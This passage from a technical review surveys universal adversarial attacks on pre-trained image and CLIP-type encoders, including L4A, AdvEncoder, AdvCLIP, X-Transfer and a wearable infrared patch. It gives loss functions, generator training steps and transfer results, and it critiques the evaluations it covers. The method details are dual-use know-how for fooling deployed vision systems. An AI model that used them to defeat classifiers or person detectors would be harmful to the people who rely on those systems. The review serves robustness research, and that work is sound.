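High alignment isn't enough by itself either. An attack that only made images brighter would have an alignment of exactly 1, because the gradient of average brightness is the same for every image. It would add the full budget to every pixel value. In the table of main results, that perturbation raised the error on ResNet101 only from 12.7% to 13.0%.

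Ban and Dong also give a proof, but only for a single layer with random weights and random images. It shows that L4A's gradients are at least as well aligned as they would be if the pattern stayed the same from one image to the next. It does not compare L4A with any other attack.

Gradient alignment correlates with transfer in a small set of attacks, mainly because of one of them. The evidence about depth is better because it comes from changing only which layers the attack targets. On the ten downstream tasks, the earlier the part of the network that Ban and Dong attacked, the more errors they caused. On ImageNet, the middle parts were the best targets. When they added the three later parts of ResNet50 to the two-layer loss with 100 times the weight, average error fell from 72.6% to 62.4%. This fits the idea that early layers keep their weaknesses through fine-tuning, but it would also fit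 the alignment theory if early layers give better-aligned gradients.

Neither account fully explains why, on ResNet101, the basic L4A caused more errors on the tuned models (67%) than on ImageNet (37%), the data the attacker used to compute the pattern. If fine-tuning only preserved the damage, we wouldn't expect an increase. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but fine-tuning may itself make a network more sensitive to such patterns. In two tasks that Ban and Dong followed over time, longer fine-tuning did reduce robustness.

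### Strong on masked autoencoders, weak on other transformers

L4A has become a standard test for defences, usually under the name PAP, for "pre-trained adversarial perturbations". For example, it is one of five universal attacks in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). Lei and colleagues describe it as working without knowledge of the pre-training data. The original experiments did not show this, because the attacker had the training images of the three main encoders.

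Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on three transformers of the same size but with different training: MAE, DINO and AugReg, which learned from ImageNet's labels. They used the same ten tasks and full fine-tuning, with a smaller budget of 10/255. The last column shows how far the attack moved the average error from its clean value towards the 96% expected from guessing.

| Encoder | Average clean error | Average error under attack | Share of the way to chance |
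|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6% | 94.7% | 98% |
| AugReg | 13.4% | 34.4% | 25% |
| DINO | 11.7% | 23.0% | 13% |

The MAE result closely replicates the original 95.3%, so the smaller budget made little difference there. It may have mattered more on the other two. A per-image attack by Zheng and colleagues averaged 88% on the DINO classifiers with the same budget, so those classifiers weren't hard to fool in general.

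Ban and Dong noted how vulnerable the one transformer they tested was. Three transformers of the same design gave very different results, so the cause of the vulnerability is more likely to be masked-image training than the architecture.

Changes to the early layers during fine-tuning can't fully explain the failures on DINO and AugReg. Zheng and colleagues also attacked models tuned with LoRA and AdaptFormer, which leave all the encoder's original weights unchanged. L4A did better on these models, but it still averaged only 46–57% on DINO and AugReg, compared with 95% on MAE.

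The three encoders seem to be weakest at different depths. Zheng and colleagues attacked one layer at a time and measured how far its output turned away from the clean version. The most vulnerable of the twelve layers were 1–3 in MAE, 7–9 in DINO and 11–12 in AugReg. They suggest that MAE's later layers gradually rebuild the picture from the early layers' output, so early damage carries through to the later layers. DINO and AugReg learn to group similar pictures together in their later layers, and may be less affected by early damage.

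Error under L4A also varied with model size, but not steadily. Across four of the tasks, it averaged 16.8% on a small AugReg transformer and 4.7% on a large one, where CIFAR-10 error was 0.9%. The paper prints 20.7% for the mid-sized model, but that row repeats the DINO results. The AugReg results it gives elsewhere for the same four tasks average 35.3%.

The attack also did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested it on six ResNet18 encoders trained on ImageNet. Their attacker had CIFAR-10 surrogate images and a budget of 10/255, and the downstream task was STL-10. The three versions of L4A averaged 32% (first layer), 42% (two layers) and 40% (noise images) across the six encoders. The 2016 universal attack averaged 46%, and both Fast Feature Fool and the feature-distance attack averaged 49%. L4A's best single result was 53.6%, on SimCLR, but no version got above 31% on DINO.

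L4A was designed to use ImageNet pictures, and CIFAR-10's tiny photographs are a poor substitute, which may explain part of the drop. The older attacks had the same surrogate images, but Zhou and colleagues gave them the advantage of a classification head trained on the encoder's own pre-training data.

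## Generators trained to produce universal noise and patches

AdvEncoder, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, makes one pattern for all images, as Ban and Dong's attack does. But it produces the pattern with a second neural network, called a generator, which the attacker trains against the public encoder. The pattern can be faint noise over the whole image or a visible patch in a corner.

### Training the generator

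The attacker draws 100 random numbers once and uses them as the generator's input throughout. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The generator turns the 100 numbers into a pattern. For noise, the attacker trims the pattern to the budget.
2. The attacker adds the noise to a batch of surrogate images, or pastes the patch over the same small area of each one.
3. The encoder computes the embeddings of the clean and the altered images.
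4. A loss scores the result, and the attacker adjusts the generator's weights in the direction that lowers it. The encoder's weights stay fixed.

After 20 passes through the surrogate images, the attacker keeps the final pattern and no longer needs the generator. Since its input never changes, the generator never sees a photograph. The surrogate images influence it only through the loss, which has three terms:

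L = L_adv + 5 L_hfc + L_q.

L_adv is the contrastive loss described earlier, which drives the altered image's embedding away from the clean one and towards those of other images. The other two terms compare the altered image x′ with the clean image x directly, without the encoder:

L_hfc = −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖ and L_q = ‖x′ − x‖.

H is a filter that keeps an image's high-frequency content (fine detail such as edges and texture) and removes broad areas of colour. Because of the minus sign, L_hfc rewards the generator for changing that detail. L_q penalizes the overall size of the change to keep it inconspicuous.

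For noise, if H just splits a picture into a coarse part and a fine part, these last two terms together favor the strongest fine-grained pattern that the budget allows, whatever the encoder or photographs. H(x + δ) − H(x) is then the fine part of δ for any photograph x. Making that part larger always lowers 5 L_hfc by more than it raises L_q, so the size penalty restrains only the coarse part. Only L_adv fits the pattern to the network under attack.

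### Two problems and two remedies

The design addresses two problems. The first is that, as noted earlier, a large shift may still leave the embedding inside its own class. Zhou and colleagues use the high-frequency term to reduce this risk. They cite evidence that image networks rely heavily on texture, and argue that changing texture is therefore more likely to change what the network recognizes in the image.

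The other problem is that fine-tuning can move the classification boundaries. An altered image may cross a boundary in the original encoder's embedding space but still be classified correctly by the downstream model. The attack therefore needs to push the embedding far enough that the image remains misclassified after a modest change in the boundaries. Zhou and colleagues expect a generator to help because generative networks are good at producing fixed patterns that work on many images.

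They illustrate both problems with t-SNE maps, which draw embeddings as points on a plane. On the maps for SimCLR, images altered by AdvEncoder form a cluster separate from the clean images, while those altered by the 2016 universal attack do not. This is suggestive at best. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so a wide gap on the map may not mean a wide gap between the embeddings.

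An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, gives more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared the full attack on six encoders with a version that lacked the high-frequency term and one that adjusted the pattern's pixels directly, without a generator. They conclude that both parts matter. But they measured only the final success rate on STL-10, so the ablation can't show that either part works for the reason given. Testing the first explanation would require counting the embeddings that moved far but stayed in their class. Testing the second would require comparing the versions on fine-tuned encoders, whereas the paper's standard downstream model trains only a linear layer. The paper also has no version that replaces the contrastive loss with a plain distance.

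### Results on 28 encoders

The main experiments used 28 ResNet18 encoders, with one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet for each of 14 training methods. The paper calls all 14 methods self-supervised, but one of them, SupCon, uses labels. The downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and 100 classes from ImageNet. The attacker's surrogate images came from either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The noise budget was 10/255. All images were 64 by 64 pixels, so a patch covering 3% of the image had about 123 pixels, roughly an 11 by 11 square.

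The paper's success rate is most likely the share of images whose predicted label changed, which is how Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal and how Lei and colleagues define the rate in their work on a defence. It is not the plain error rate that Ban and Dong use, because on STL-10 the classifiers on six of the ImageNet-trained encoders got 34–38% of clean images wrong, yet one rival attack has a success rate of 6.76%.

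Noise scored between 61% and 88% depending on the encoder, and patches between 78% and 95%, averaged over the eight combinations of surrogate images and task. The next table instead gives percentages averaged over the 14 training methods.

| Surrogate images → task | Noise, CIFAR-10 encoders | Noise, ImageNet encoders | Patch, CIFAR-10 encoders | Patch, ImageNet encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 (same set) | 83.9 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
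| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 52.6 | 56.7 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 85.2 | 71.9 | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 79.6 | 73.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet → STL-10 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet → GTSRB | 90.2 | 78.3 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet (same set) | 87.9 | 78.8 | 97.5 | 98.7 |

An attack that makes the classifier give every image the same label can cause errors on at most about 90% of images in the two ten-class tasks and 99% in the 100-class task. On GTSRB this ceiling averages about 98%, but it depends on the label because some signs are much more common than others. Patches on ImageNet-trained encoders essentially reach this ceiling.

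The individual results strongly suggest that many of these classifiers gave a single label to almost every image. With the ImageNet-trained SwAV encoder and CIFAR-10 as the task, Zhou and colleagues trained four patches, using CIFAR-10, ImageNet, STL-10 and traffic signs as surrogate images. All four scored 90.06%. Four different patches would be unlikely to match to two decimal places unless the classifier gave the same label to almost every image in all four tests. DeepCluster v2 has a similar run of identical scores at 89.22%. These figures also fit the view that the score counts changed labels rather than errors, because giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label would produce an error rate of exactly 90%.

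Patches beat noise in most settings, but they can also change the image more. On a 64 by 64 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the full noise budget has a Euclidean length of about 4.3, while a patch of 123 pixels that changes each colour value by half the range has a length of about 9.6. Even patches covering 0.5% of the image, about 20 pixels, scored around 80% or more on CIFAR-10. The experiments paste every patch digitally into the same corner, so they don't show how well a printed sticker would work at another position or angle.

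Noise was clearly weakest on STL-10. The same patterns did far better on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, so the subject matter can't be the reason. Resolution may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 photographs are enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels and so contain little fine detail, while STL-10 photographs start at 96 by 96 and keep some after shrinking. Fine-grained noise could stand out more in the enlarged pictures. Patches, which don't depend on faint detail, did about equally well on the two tasks.

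Some of these victims classified even clean images poorly, with accuracy of 38–57% on the 100 ImageNet classes and 69–74% on CIFAR-10 for the ImageNet-trained encoders. Many of their predictions probably had small margins, so even an undirected change might flip them. The experiments include no controls with random noise of the same strength or a patch of random colours, so it is unclear how much of the effect requires the encoder's weights.

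Lei and colleagues repeated the noise attack on 11 of the 14 training methods, using CIFAR-10 surrogates and the same budget, and reported plain accuracy. Their classifier heads had three fully connected layers instead of one linear layer.

| Encoders' training data → task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of the way to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 22.4% | 85% |
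| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 42% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 14.9% | 92% |
| ImageNet → STL-10 | 63.7% | 36.0% | 52% |

This broadly confirms the original results, including the gap between CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It also shows that the attack doesn't need a linear head. On Animals-10, which the original experiments didn't include, the accuracy of classifiers built on CIFAR-10-trained encoders fell from 88.5% to 54.2%.

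AdvEncoder also works on image retrieval, which needs no classification head. A retrieval system returns the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. With six ImageNet-trained encoders and clean queries from STL-10, the top result belonged to the right class 66–100% of the time. Adding AdvEncoder's noise to the queries reduced this to 10–12%, about the same as picking a stored picture at random. On STL-10, the noise changed only 53–62% of the answers from classifiers built on the same encoders. The noise probably affects retrieval more because it shifts all embeddings in a similar direction. This can leave every query nearest to the same few stored pictures, while a linear head may still pick up the remaining differences between queries.

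### Which surrogate images and encoders matter

Zhou and colleagues' averages for noise support the conclusion that ImageNet makes the best surrogate set. This is simpler than their own conclusion, that the attack works better when the surrogate images resemble the encoder's training data and the downstream images. The appendix adds STL-10 and GTSRB as surrogates, for a total of four sets. ImageNet gave the highest average in seven of the eight combinations of encoder training data and task. On STL-10 with ImageNet-trained encoders, for example, patterns trained on ImageNet averaged 64.3%, compared with 54.2% for patterns trained on STL-10 itself. The exception was CIFAR-10-trained encoders on CIFAR-10, where CIFAR-10 surrogates led by about one point.

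So an attacker gains little from having photographs like the victim's. ImageNet may do well because it is larger and more varied, or because its photographs contain more detail. Noise generally worked better as Zhou and colleagues increased the number of surrogate images from 100 to 50,000, while patches did well even with 100.

The paper also ranks MoCo and SimCLR as more robust training methods than BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon. This ranking holds for noise on the CIFAR-10-trained encoders, where MoCo v2 averaged 61% and SupCon 88%. It doesn't hold on the ImageNet-trained encoders, where SupCon had the lowest average of all 14 methods, at 67%, and MoCo v2 and SimCLR were in the middle at about 73%.

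Çağatan and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they used other universal perturbations on ImageNet-trained ResNet50 encoders. The first version of MoCo lost 77% of its accuracy, while the second lost 39%. They attribute most of that improvement to an extra nonlinear layer used during training. Two versions of one method can differ this much, so the name of a training method is a poor guide to how robust its encoders will be.

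### Was the comparison with older attacks fair?

In Zhou and colleagues' STL-10 comparison, AdvEncoder's noise scored 53–62% on the six encoders, compared with 31–54% for the strongest version of the first-layer attack. NAG, an older generator-based method, did worst, averaging 15%. AdvEncoder's patches averaged 88%, compared with 53% for an earlier method that optimizes the patch directly.

AdvEncoder outperformed every competing attack on all six encoders. Its lead over the best competing noise attack was 14.6 points on DINO and between 2 and 9 points on the other five. The comparison reports a single score for each attack and encoder, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance.

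The test conditions also favoured AdvEncoder. Zhou and colleagues write that the first-layer attack relies heavily on the pre-training data, but they test it without those data. The older label-based attacks had to compute their patterns on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, which their ImageNet classification heads would often mislabel.

This is a fair test of an attacker who has no suitable photographs, but such an attacker is a little artificial here because anyone can download ImageNet, and publishers of encoders usually say what they trained them on. AdvEncoder's own average on these six encoders rises from 56% to 65% when the surrogate images come from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report how much the older attacks would gain from the same change, so it establishes that AdvEncoder does better than they do with poor surrogates, but not which attack is best with good ones.

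### Using the pattern on a different encoder

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong encoder. They computed noise on one encoder and applied it to traffic-sign classifiers built on others, again with CIFAR-10 surrogates. They used six training methods.

When the attacker guessed the wrong encoder but both encoders had been trained on ImageNet, the noise was only slightly less effective. Its average success rate was 70% on the encoder it was computed for and 64% on encoders trained by another method, with individual results from 52% to 74%. The classifiers labeled 90–95% of clean traffic signs correctly, so poor accuracy on clean images can't explain the noise's success.

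Transfer from CIFAR-10-trained encoders to ImageNet-trained ones was less reliable. Noise from five of the six sources scored 51–64%, but noise from BYOL scored only 22–37%, despite scoring 85% on its own encoder. An attacker could not have predicted this drop from results on the source encoder alone.

All these encoders share the ResNet18 design, so the experiment covers cases where the attacker guesses the wrong training method or training data, but not the wrong architecture. It also can't separate the effect of weaknesses the encoders share from the general effect of fine-grained noise. Two of the three loss terms don't involve the encoder, and training a pattern on those two alone would show how much of the transfer they account for.

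### Later generators take the image as input

More recent work keeps the generator but drops the universal pattern. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei and colleagues try to make the classifier assign a chosen label to every image, using a generator that takes each image and produces a perturbation specific to it. The attacker therefore needs the image in advance, as in any per-image attack, but runs the generator only once per image instead of taking many gradient steps.

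To test whether this change mattered, Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one shared noise pattern and optimized its pixels directly. With Animals-10 surrogates and seven encoders, the shared pattern produced the chosen label on average for 35% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of STL-10 images and 9% of Animals-10 images. The generator achieved more than 99.9% on all three. They attribute the difference to each image needing its own perturbation. That is plausible, but the experiment removed both the generator and the fitting to each image. Testing AdvEncoder's design, a generator with a fixed input, would have shown which mattered more. Their attack also has a harder goal than AdvEncoder's, because it must produce a particular label rather than any wrong one.

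*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes another generator that takes the photograph as input. The attack has no target label. The generator is trained to make the altered image's features inside self-supervised vision transformers differ from the clean image's, while a limit is kept on how much each pixel can change.

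## Universal attacks on image-text encoders

Because CLIP's image and text encoders share one embedding space, a user can build a classifier without training a head. The user writes one prompt per class. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives "an image of X" as a typical wording, where X is the class name. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the classifier picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's by cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples.

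If all embeddings have length 1, the prompt embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear head without constants, and the earlier rule for when a shift flips the answer still holds. This head is less secret than a trained one because the text encoder is also public, so an attacker who guesses the class names and the prompt wording can compute the weights. The attacks below use either no text or the captions that come with the surrogate images, so they don't rely on such guesses.

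A user can also train a linear probe on the image embeddings without using the text encoder, or build a system that retrieves captions for a photograph or photographs for a sentence.

It matters a great deal whether the victim uses the exact encoder the attacker downloaded or a different one of the same kind. Several organisations have published CLIP-type encoders trained on different data, and Huang and colleagues alone used more than 70. An attacker who knows only that a classifier is "built on CLIP" may easily pick the wrong encoder.

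### Leaving a class without leaving its caption

Captions and photographs occupy different places in the shared space, so an attack can fool a linear probe and still fail against a zero-shot classifier. Picture embeddings as directions on a circle:

| | Direction |
|---|---|
| Dog photographs | 0° |
| Cat photographs | 40° |
| Caption "a dog" | −10° |
| Caption "a cat" | 70° |

For example, dog photographs might lie at 0° and cat photographs at 40° on a circle, with the caption "a dog" at −10° and "a cat" at 70°. Clean photographs then match the right captions. A cat photograph is 30° from "a cat" and 50° from "a dog". A linear probe trained on the photographs would put its boundary roughly halfway between the two groups, at 20°, while the boundary between the captions is at 30°. If an attack turns a dog photograph to 25°, the probe classifies it as a cat, but the photograph still matches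 "a dog" because it is 35° from that caption and 45° from "a cat". With differently placed captions, a small shift could change the zero-shot classifier's prediction but not the probe's.

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example of a dog and a cat to argue that moving an image away from its clean embedding is not enough. It shares several researchers with AdvEncoder and uses the same kind of generator to make a corner patch covering 3% of the image.

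### How AdvCLIP trains its patch

The attacker needs surrogate photographs with captions. One part of the loss, L_adv, has two contrastive terms. The first compares image embeddings, as in AdvEncoder, and the second pushes the altered image's embedding away from the image's own caption and towards other captions.

Another part, L_tpd, concerns how the images in a batch lie relative to each other. The attack builds a neighbourhood graph, in which every pair of images has a link with a weight:

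p(i|j) = [2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)] / Σₖ [2 − (dⱼₖ − ρⱼ)].

Here d is the cosine distance between two embeddings (1 minus their cosine similarity), ρⱼ is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over all the other images. The weight stands for the probability that image i is a neighbour of image j. If the three other images are at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from image j, the numerators are 2, 1.7 and 1.2, and the probabilities are 41%, 35% and 24%.

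The attack builds separate graphs from the clean images, their captions and the altered images, then increases the cross-entropy between the altered-image graph and each of the other two. Cross-entropy is high when the altered-image graph gives low probabilities to pairs that used to be close neighbours. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave every distance unchanged, so this loss favours patches that move different images differently. The loss may be rather insensitive to changes in distance, though, because even very unequal distances give fairly similar probabilities, as in the example.

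The full loss for the generator is

L = 10 L_adv + 5 L_tpd + L_q + L_gan.

L_q is the size penalty used in AdvEncoder. L_gan comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish clean images from patched ones while the generator learns to produce patched images that the discriminator classifies as clean. Zhou and colleagues added L_gan to make the patched images look more natural, although the patch remains visible.

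### Results when the victim uses the same encoder

Zhou and colleagues assume that users train only a linear layer and leave CLIP unchanged. They argue that fine-tuning CLIP would remove the reason for choosing it. All their main results therefore concern victims whose encoder has the same weights as the attacker's.

They tested five of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, two of them ResNets and three of them vision transformers (ViT). The retrieval tests used four captioned datasets, each of which also served as surrogate data in turn. The classification tests used those four and CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, with two sets of surrogate images. The paper's success rate is the drop in the victim's score, in percentage points, so it can't exceed the clean score. These are the averages for each encoder:

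| CLIP encoder | Retrieval with an image query | Retrieval with a text query | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 39.6 | 31.3 | 62.5 |
| ResNet101 | 31.8 | 15.3 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.9 | 53.2 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 46.1 | 29.8 | 69.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 50.4 | 28.1 | 56.4 |

Patches trained on NUS-WIDE, one of the captioned sets, caused the following drops, averaged over the five encoders. The retrieval drops are also averaged over the two kinds of query.

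| Downstream data | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 33.0 | 49.1 |
| Pascal-Sentence | 46.2 | 50.8 |
| Wikipedia | 35.9 | 43.2 |
| XmediaNet | 51.7 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 63.3 |
| STL-10 | – | 57.9 |
| GTSRB | – | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | – | 72.1 |

A small drop may only mean that the victim model performed poorly before the attack, so comparing the rows doesn't show which tasks resist it best.

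The attack reduced retrieval accuracy less for text queries than for image queries on every encoder, which may be because all the photographs share one patch. Suppose the patch shifts every photograph's embedding by the same Δ. If the query is a caption with embedding t and all the stored photographs carry the patch, every photograph's score changes by the same amount, t·Δ, so the ranking stays the same. If the query is a patched photograph, the score of each stored caption with embedding c changes by c·Δ, which can vary between captions and reorder them.

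On ViT-B/16, the patch trained on NUS-WIDE lowered STL-10 accuracy by 95.6 points, leaving at most 4.4%. That is well below the 10% expected if every image got the same label, so the classifier must have given different classes different wrong labels. The patch trained on XmediaNet lowered the same classifier's accuracy by only 20.9 points. An attacker without access to the downstream task couldn't tell which patch worked better.

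Zhou and colleagues suggest that large surrogate sets such as NUS-WIDE and XmediaNet work better. In retrieval on ResNet50, patches made with these two sets caused average drops of 48 and 45 points, compared with 22 and 27 for the small Pascal-Sentence and Wikipedia sets. But on ViT-L/14, the Wikipedia patch caused the largest drop, at 52 points, and the NUS-WIDE patch caused the smallest, at 27.

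The paper's comparison with older attacks looks too favourable to AdvCLIP. On two encoders and two retrieval tasks, AdvCLIP lowered scores by 44 to 67 points, while Ban and Dong's first-layer attack lowered them by at most 6. But in Ban and Dong's own tests on a fully fine-tuned CLIP ResNet50, their attack gave an average error of 93.6%. The tasks and training differ, and the strength of the noise may too, but it is hard to believe that the same attack barely affects CLIP in one setting and causes errors on almost every image in the other.

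### Results on a different CLIP encoder

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) retested AdvCLIP and several later attacks on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each. The attacker computed a pattern with a budget of 12/255 on CLIP ViT-B/16 and applied it to five CLIP encoders. The table gives the percentage of image queries for which the attack spoiled the top result.

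| Attack | ViT-B/16 (same encoder) | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 76.1 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| SGA | 92.4 | 38.4 | 33.8 | 20.5 | 17.8 |
| ETU | 88.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 22.6 | 20.9 |
| HRA, image only | 80.5 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 28.3 | 36.8 |

SGA combines gradients from several batches of images. ETU mixes surrogate images together so that the pattern doesn't depend on particular ones. HRA, a newer attack by the same three researchers, combines each gradient with the previous step's and with an estimate of the gradients a few steps ahead. HRA was less successful than ETU on the encoder used to make the pattern but more successful on the other four.

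AdvCLIP did worst in every column. Its original form is a visible patch, so a comparison with faint noise may understate its effectiveness. Still, three attacks that lack its neighbourhood graph beat it on the encoder it was trained against, so it is doubtful that an attack on CLIP needs such a graph.

The full version of HRA also replaces one word in each caption, as does C-PGC, a generator-based attack from *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024). An attacker who can alter only the photograph can't change the caption. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing one word and not the image spoiled 32–42% of the top results, so the main figures for these combined attacks overstate the effect of the image pattern alone.

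C-PGC's way of choosing captions is relevant to image attacks all the same. Its generator pushes an altered image towards whichever captions in a random sample lie farthest from the clean image. When Fang and colleagues used random captions instead, success on ALBEF, another image-text model, fell from 90% to 62% with the attacker's own copy as the victim. (These figures include the changed word.)

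Transfer also depends on direction. Zhang and colleagues' ETU pattern for ViT-B/16 succeeded 57% of the time against ResNet50, but the one for ResNet50 succeeded only 9% of the time against ViT-B/16, despite a 96% success rate on ResNet50 itself. Fang and colleagues found the same imbalance with ETU, which succeeded 58% of the time when transferred from a CLIP transformer to a CLIP ResNet and 22% the other way. An attacker unsure of the victim's encoder would do better to start from a transformer. Similar design can't explain the imbalance, because the ViT-B/16 pattern did worse on the other two transformers than on the ResNets. Perhaps CLIP's ResNets are easier to disturb.

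An attack that is strong against one CLIP encoder can be nearly useless against another, as a physical patch for infrared cameras illustrates. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested encoders from OpenAI, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP after adapting each to infrared images with LoRA. An evolutionary search adjusts the shape of the patch, a grid of curved lines, and keeps the variants that score best. Variants score higher if they change the neighbourhood graph of the embeddings of pictures of people, as in AdvCLIP, and if they move those embeddings in directions other than those in which clean pictures of people normally differ, such as pose and size. Movement along those normal directions would probably leave the image in its class.

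The attack succeeds when the classifier gives a picture of a person any label other than "person". The averages below cover patches made with five infrared datasets.

| Patch made on | Success on the same encoder | Success on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 25% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 42% | 20% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 47% | 8% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 56% | 17% |

Three simpler patch designs scored 18–34% on the encoders they were optimized for, so much of the success on other encoders may come from just covering part of the person. The same-encoder figures assume access that an attacker with only the public weights wouldn't have, because the search used embeddings from the LoRA-tuned encoders themselves. With that access, the patch also worked in a real-world test. When a volunteer wore it under an outer garment, it changed the label in 71% of video frames indoors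 and 74% outdoors, at distances of about 6 to 13 metres.

### X-Transfer's pool of encoders

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can try to find a pattern that works on many encoders at once. X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP-type encoders. It optimizes the pattern to lower the average cosine similarity between clean and altered image embeddings, without using captions.

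Computing gradients for 64 large encoders at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer picks a few each time. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play without knowing which pay best. Each encoder i gets the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of its recent losses, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen it and n is the total number of choices so far. A high Rᵢ means that altered images still look much like clean ones to that encoder, so the pattern needs more work there. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely tried. Suppose n is 100. An encoder with an average loss of 0.6 after 10 choices scores 1.56, while one with an average loss of 0.3 after only 3 choices scores 2.05 and gets its turn first.

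At each step, the attack selects the 4, 8 or 16 highest-scoring encoders, depending on the size of the pool. It averages their losses, changes every pixel value of the pattern by 0.5/255, and clips each value to between -12/255 and 12/255. The attack makes one pass through ImageNet to produce the final pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested it on nine encoders outside the pool: the five that AdvCLIP attacked, and four from the SigLIP, EVA, CLIPA and MetaCLIP families. They measured success as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table shows average results over eight datasets for zero-shot classification, and results on MSCOCO, a large set of captioned photographs, for retrieval.

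| Attack and its surrogate encoders | Zero-shot classification | Retrieval, image query | Retrieval, text query |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| ETU, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.8 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| C-PGC, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| Meta-UAP, three ImageNet classifiers | 50.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| X-Transfer's objective, one encoder | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
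| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

Surprisingly, Meta-UAP did about as well as the attacks designed for CLIP, even though it used no CLIP encoder, only three ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Access to a single other CLIP encoder therefore seems to give an attacker little advantage against an unfamiliar CLIP encoder.

Using a pool of encoders gives a large gain, and most of it comes from the variety of encoders rather than how they are selected. With 16 encoders, choosing one at random at each step gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule. The rule may not differ much from random choice in practice. By the end of such a run, each encoder has been chosen roughly 300 times, but the bonus for rarely chosen encoders is still about 0.23, which is large compared with losses that can't exceed 1. Choosing one encoder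 per step worked about as well as using all 16 and cut the computing time from 8 GPU-days to 0.3.

X-Transfer never used the nine victims, but its largest pool contains encoders closely related to four of them. For instance, it includes a larger SigLIP encoder trained on the same data as the SigLIP victim, and smaller MetaCLIP encoders trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP victim. Adding these related encoders may explain some of the improvement from 16 to 64 encoders. They can't explain the whole result, because the pool of 16 already reached 69.2% without any SigLIP or MetaCLIP encoder. No pool contains encoders this closely related to the five OpenAI victims, whose training data are private.

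X-Transfer beat all the other attacks on all nine victims, including SigLIP. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the two 2026 studies tested the newer version, SigLIP 2.

With the pool of 64, success was 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, but 63.4% on ImageNet and 57.1% on STL-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier that dropped from 95% accuracy to random guessing would have a relative loss of 89.5%, so the attack made the CIFAR-10 classifier fail almost completely. AdvEncoder's noise showed the same gap between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which adds some support to the idea that resolution causes it.

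The wrong answers also differed between datasets. With the pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 88% of CIFAR-10 images as "ship" and 99% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray". On ImageNet the most common answer, "jay", made up only 18%. The patterns look like buildings with scraps of lettering. Patterns computed on encoders trained with satellite pictures look like satellite pictures, so the encoders' training data evidently shape the patterns. The choice of surrogate images matters much less. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO lowered the average success of the 16-encoder version only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

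Huang and colleagues also made visible patches, whose average zero-shot success rose from 49.9% with the pool of 16 encoders to 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. The patch from the pool of 64 also defeated two adversarially trained CLIP encoders that had largely resisted the faint noise. The attack penalizes covering more of the image but sets no fixed limit on patch size, and the penalty for the pool of 64 was a third of that for the pool of 16. The jump to 96.0% could therefore be due at least partly to a larger patch rather than to the additional encoders.

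## Perturbations computed separately for each image

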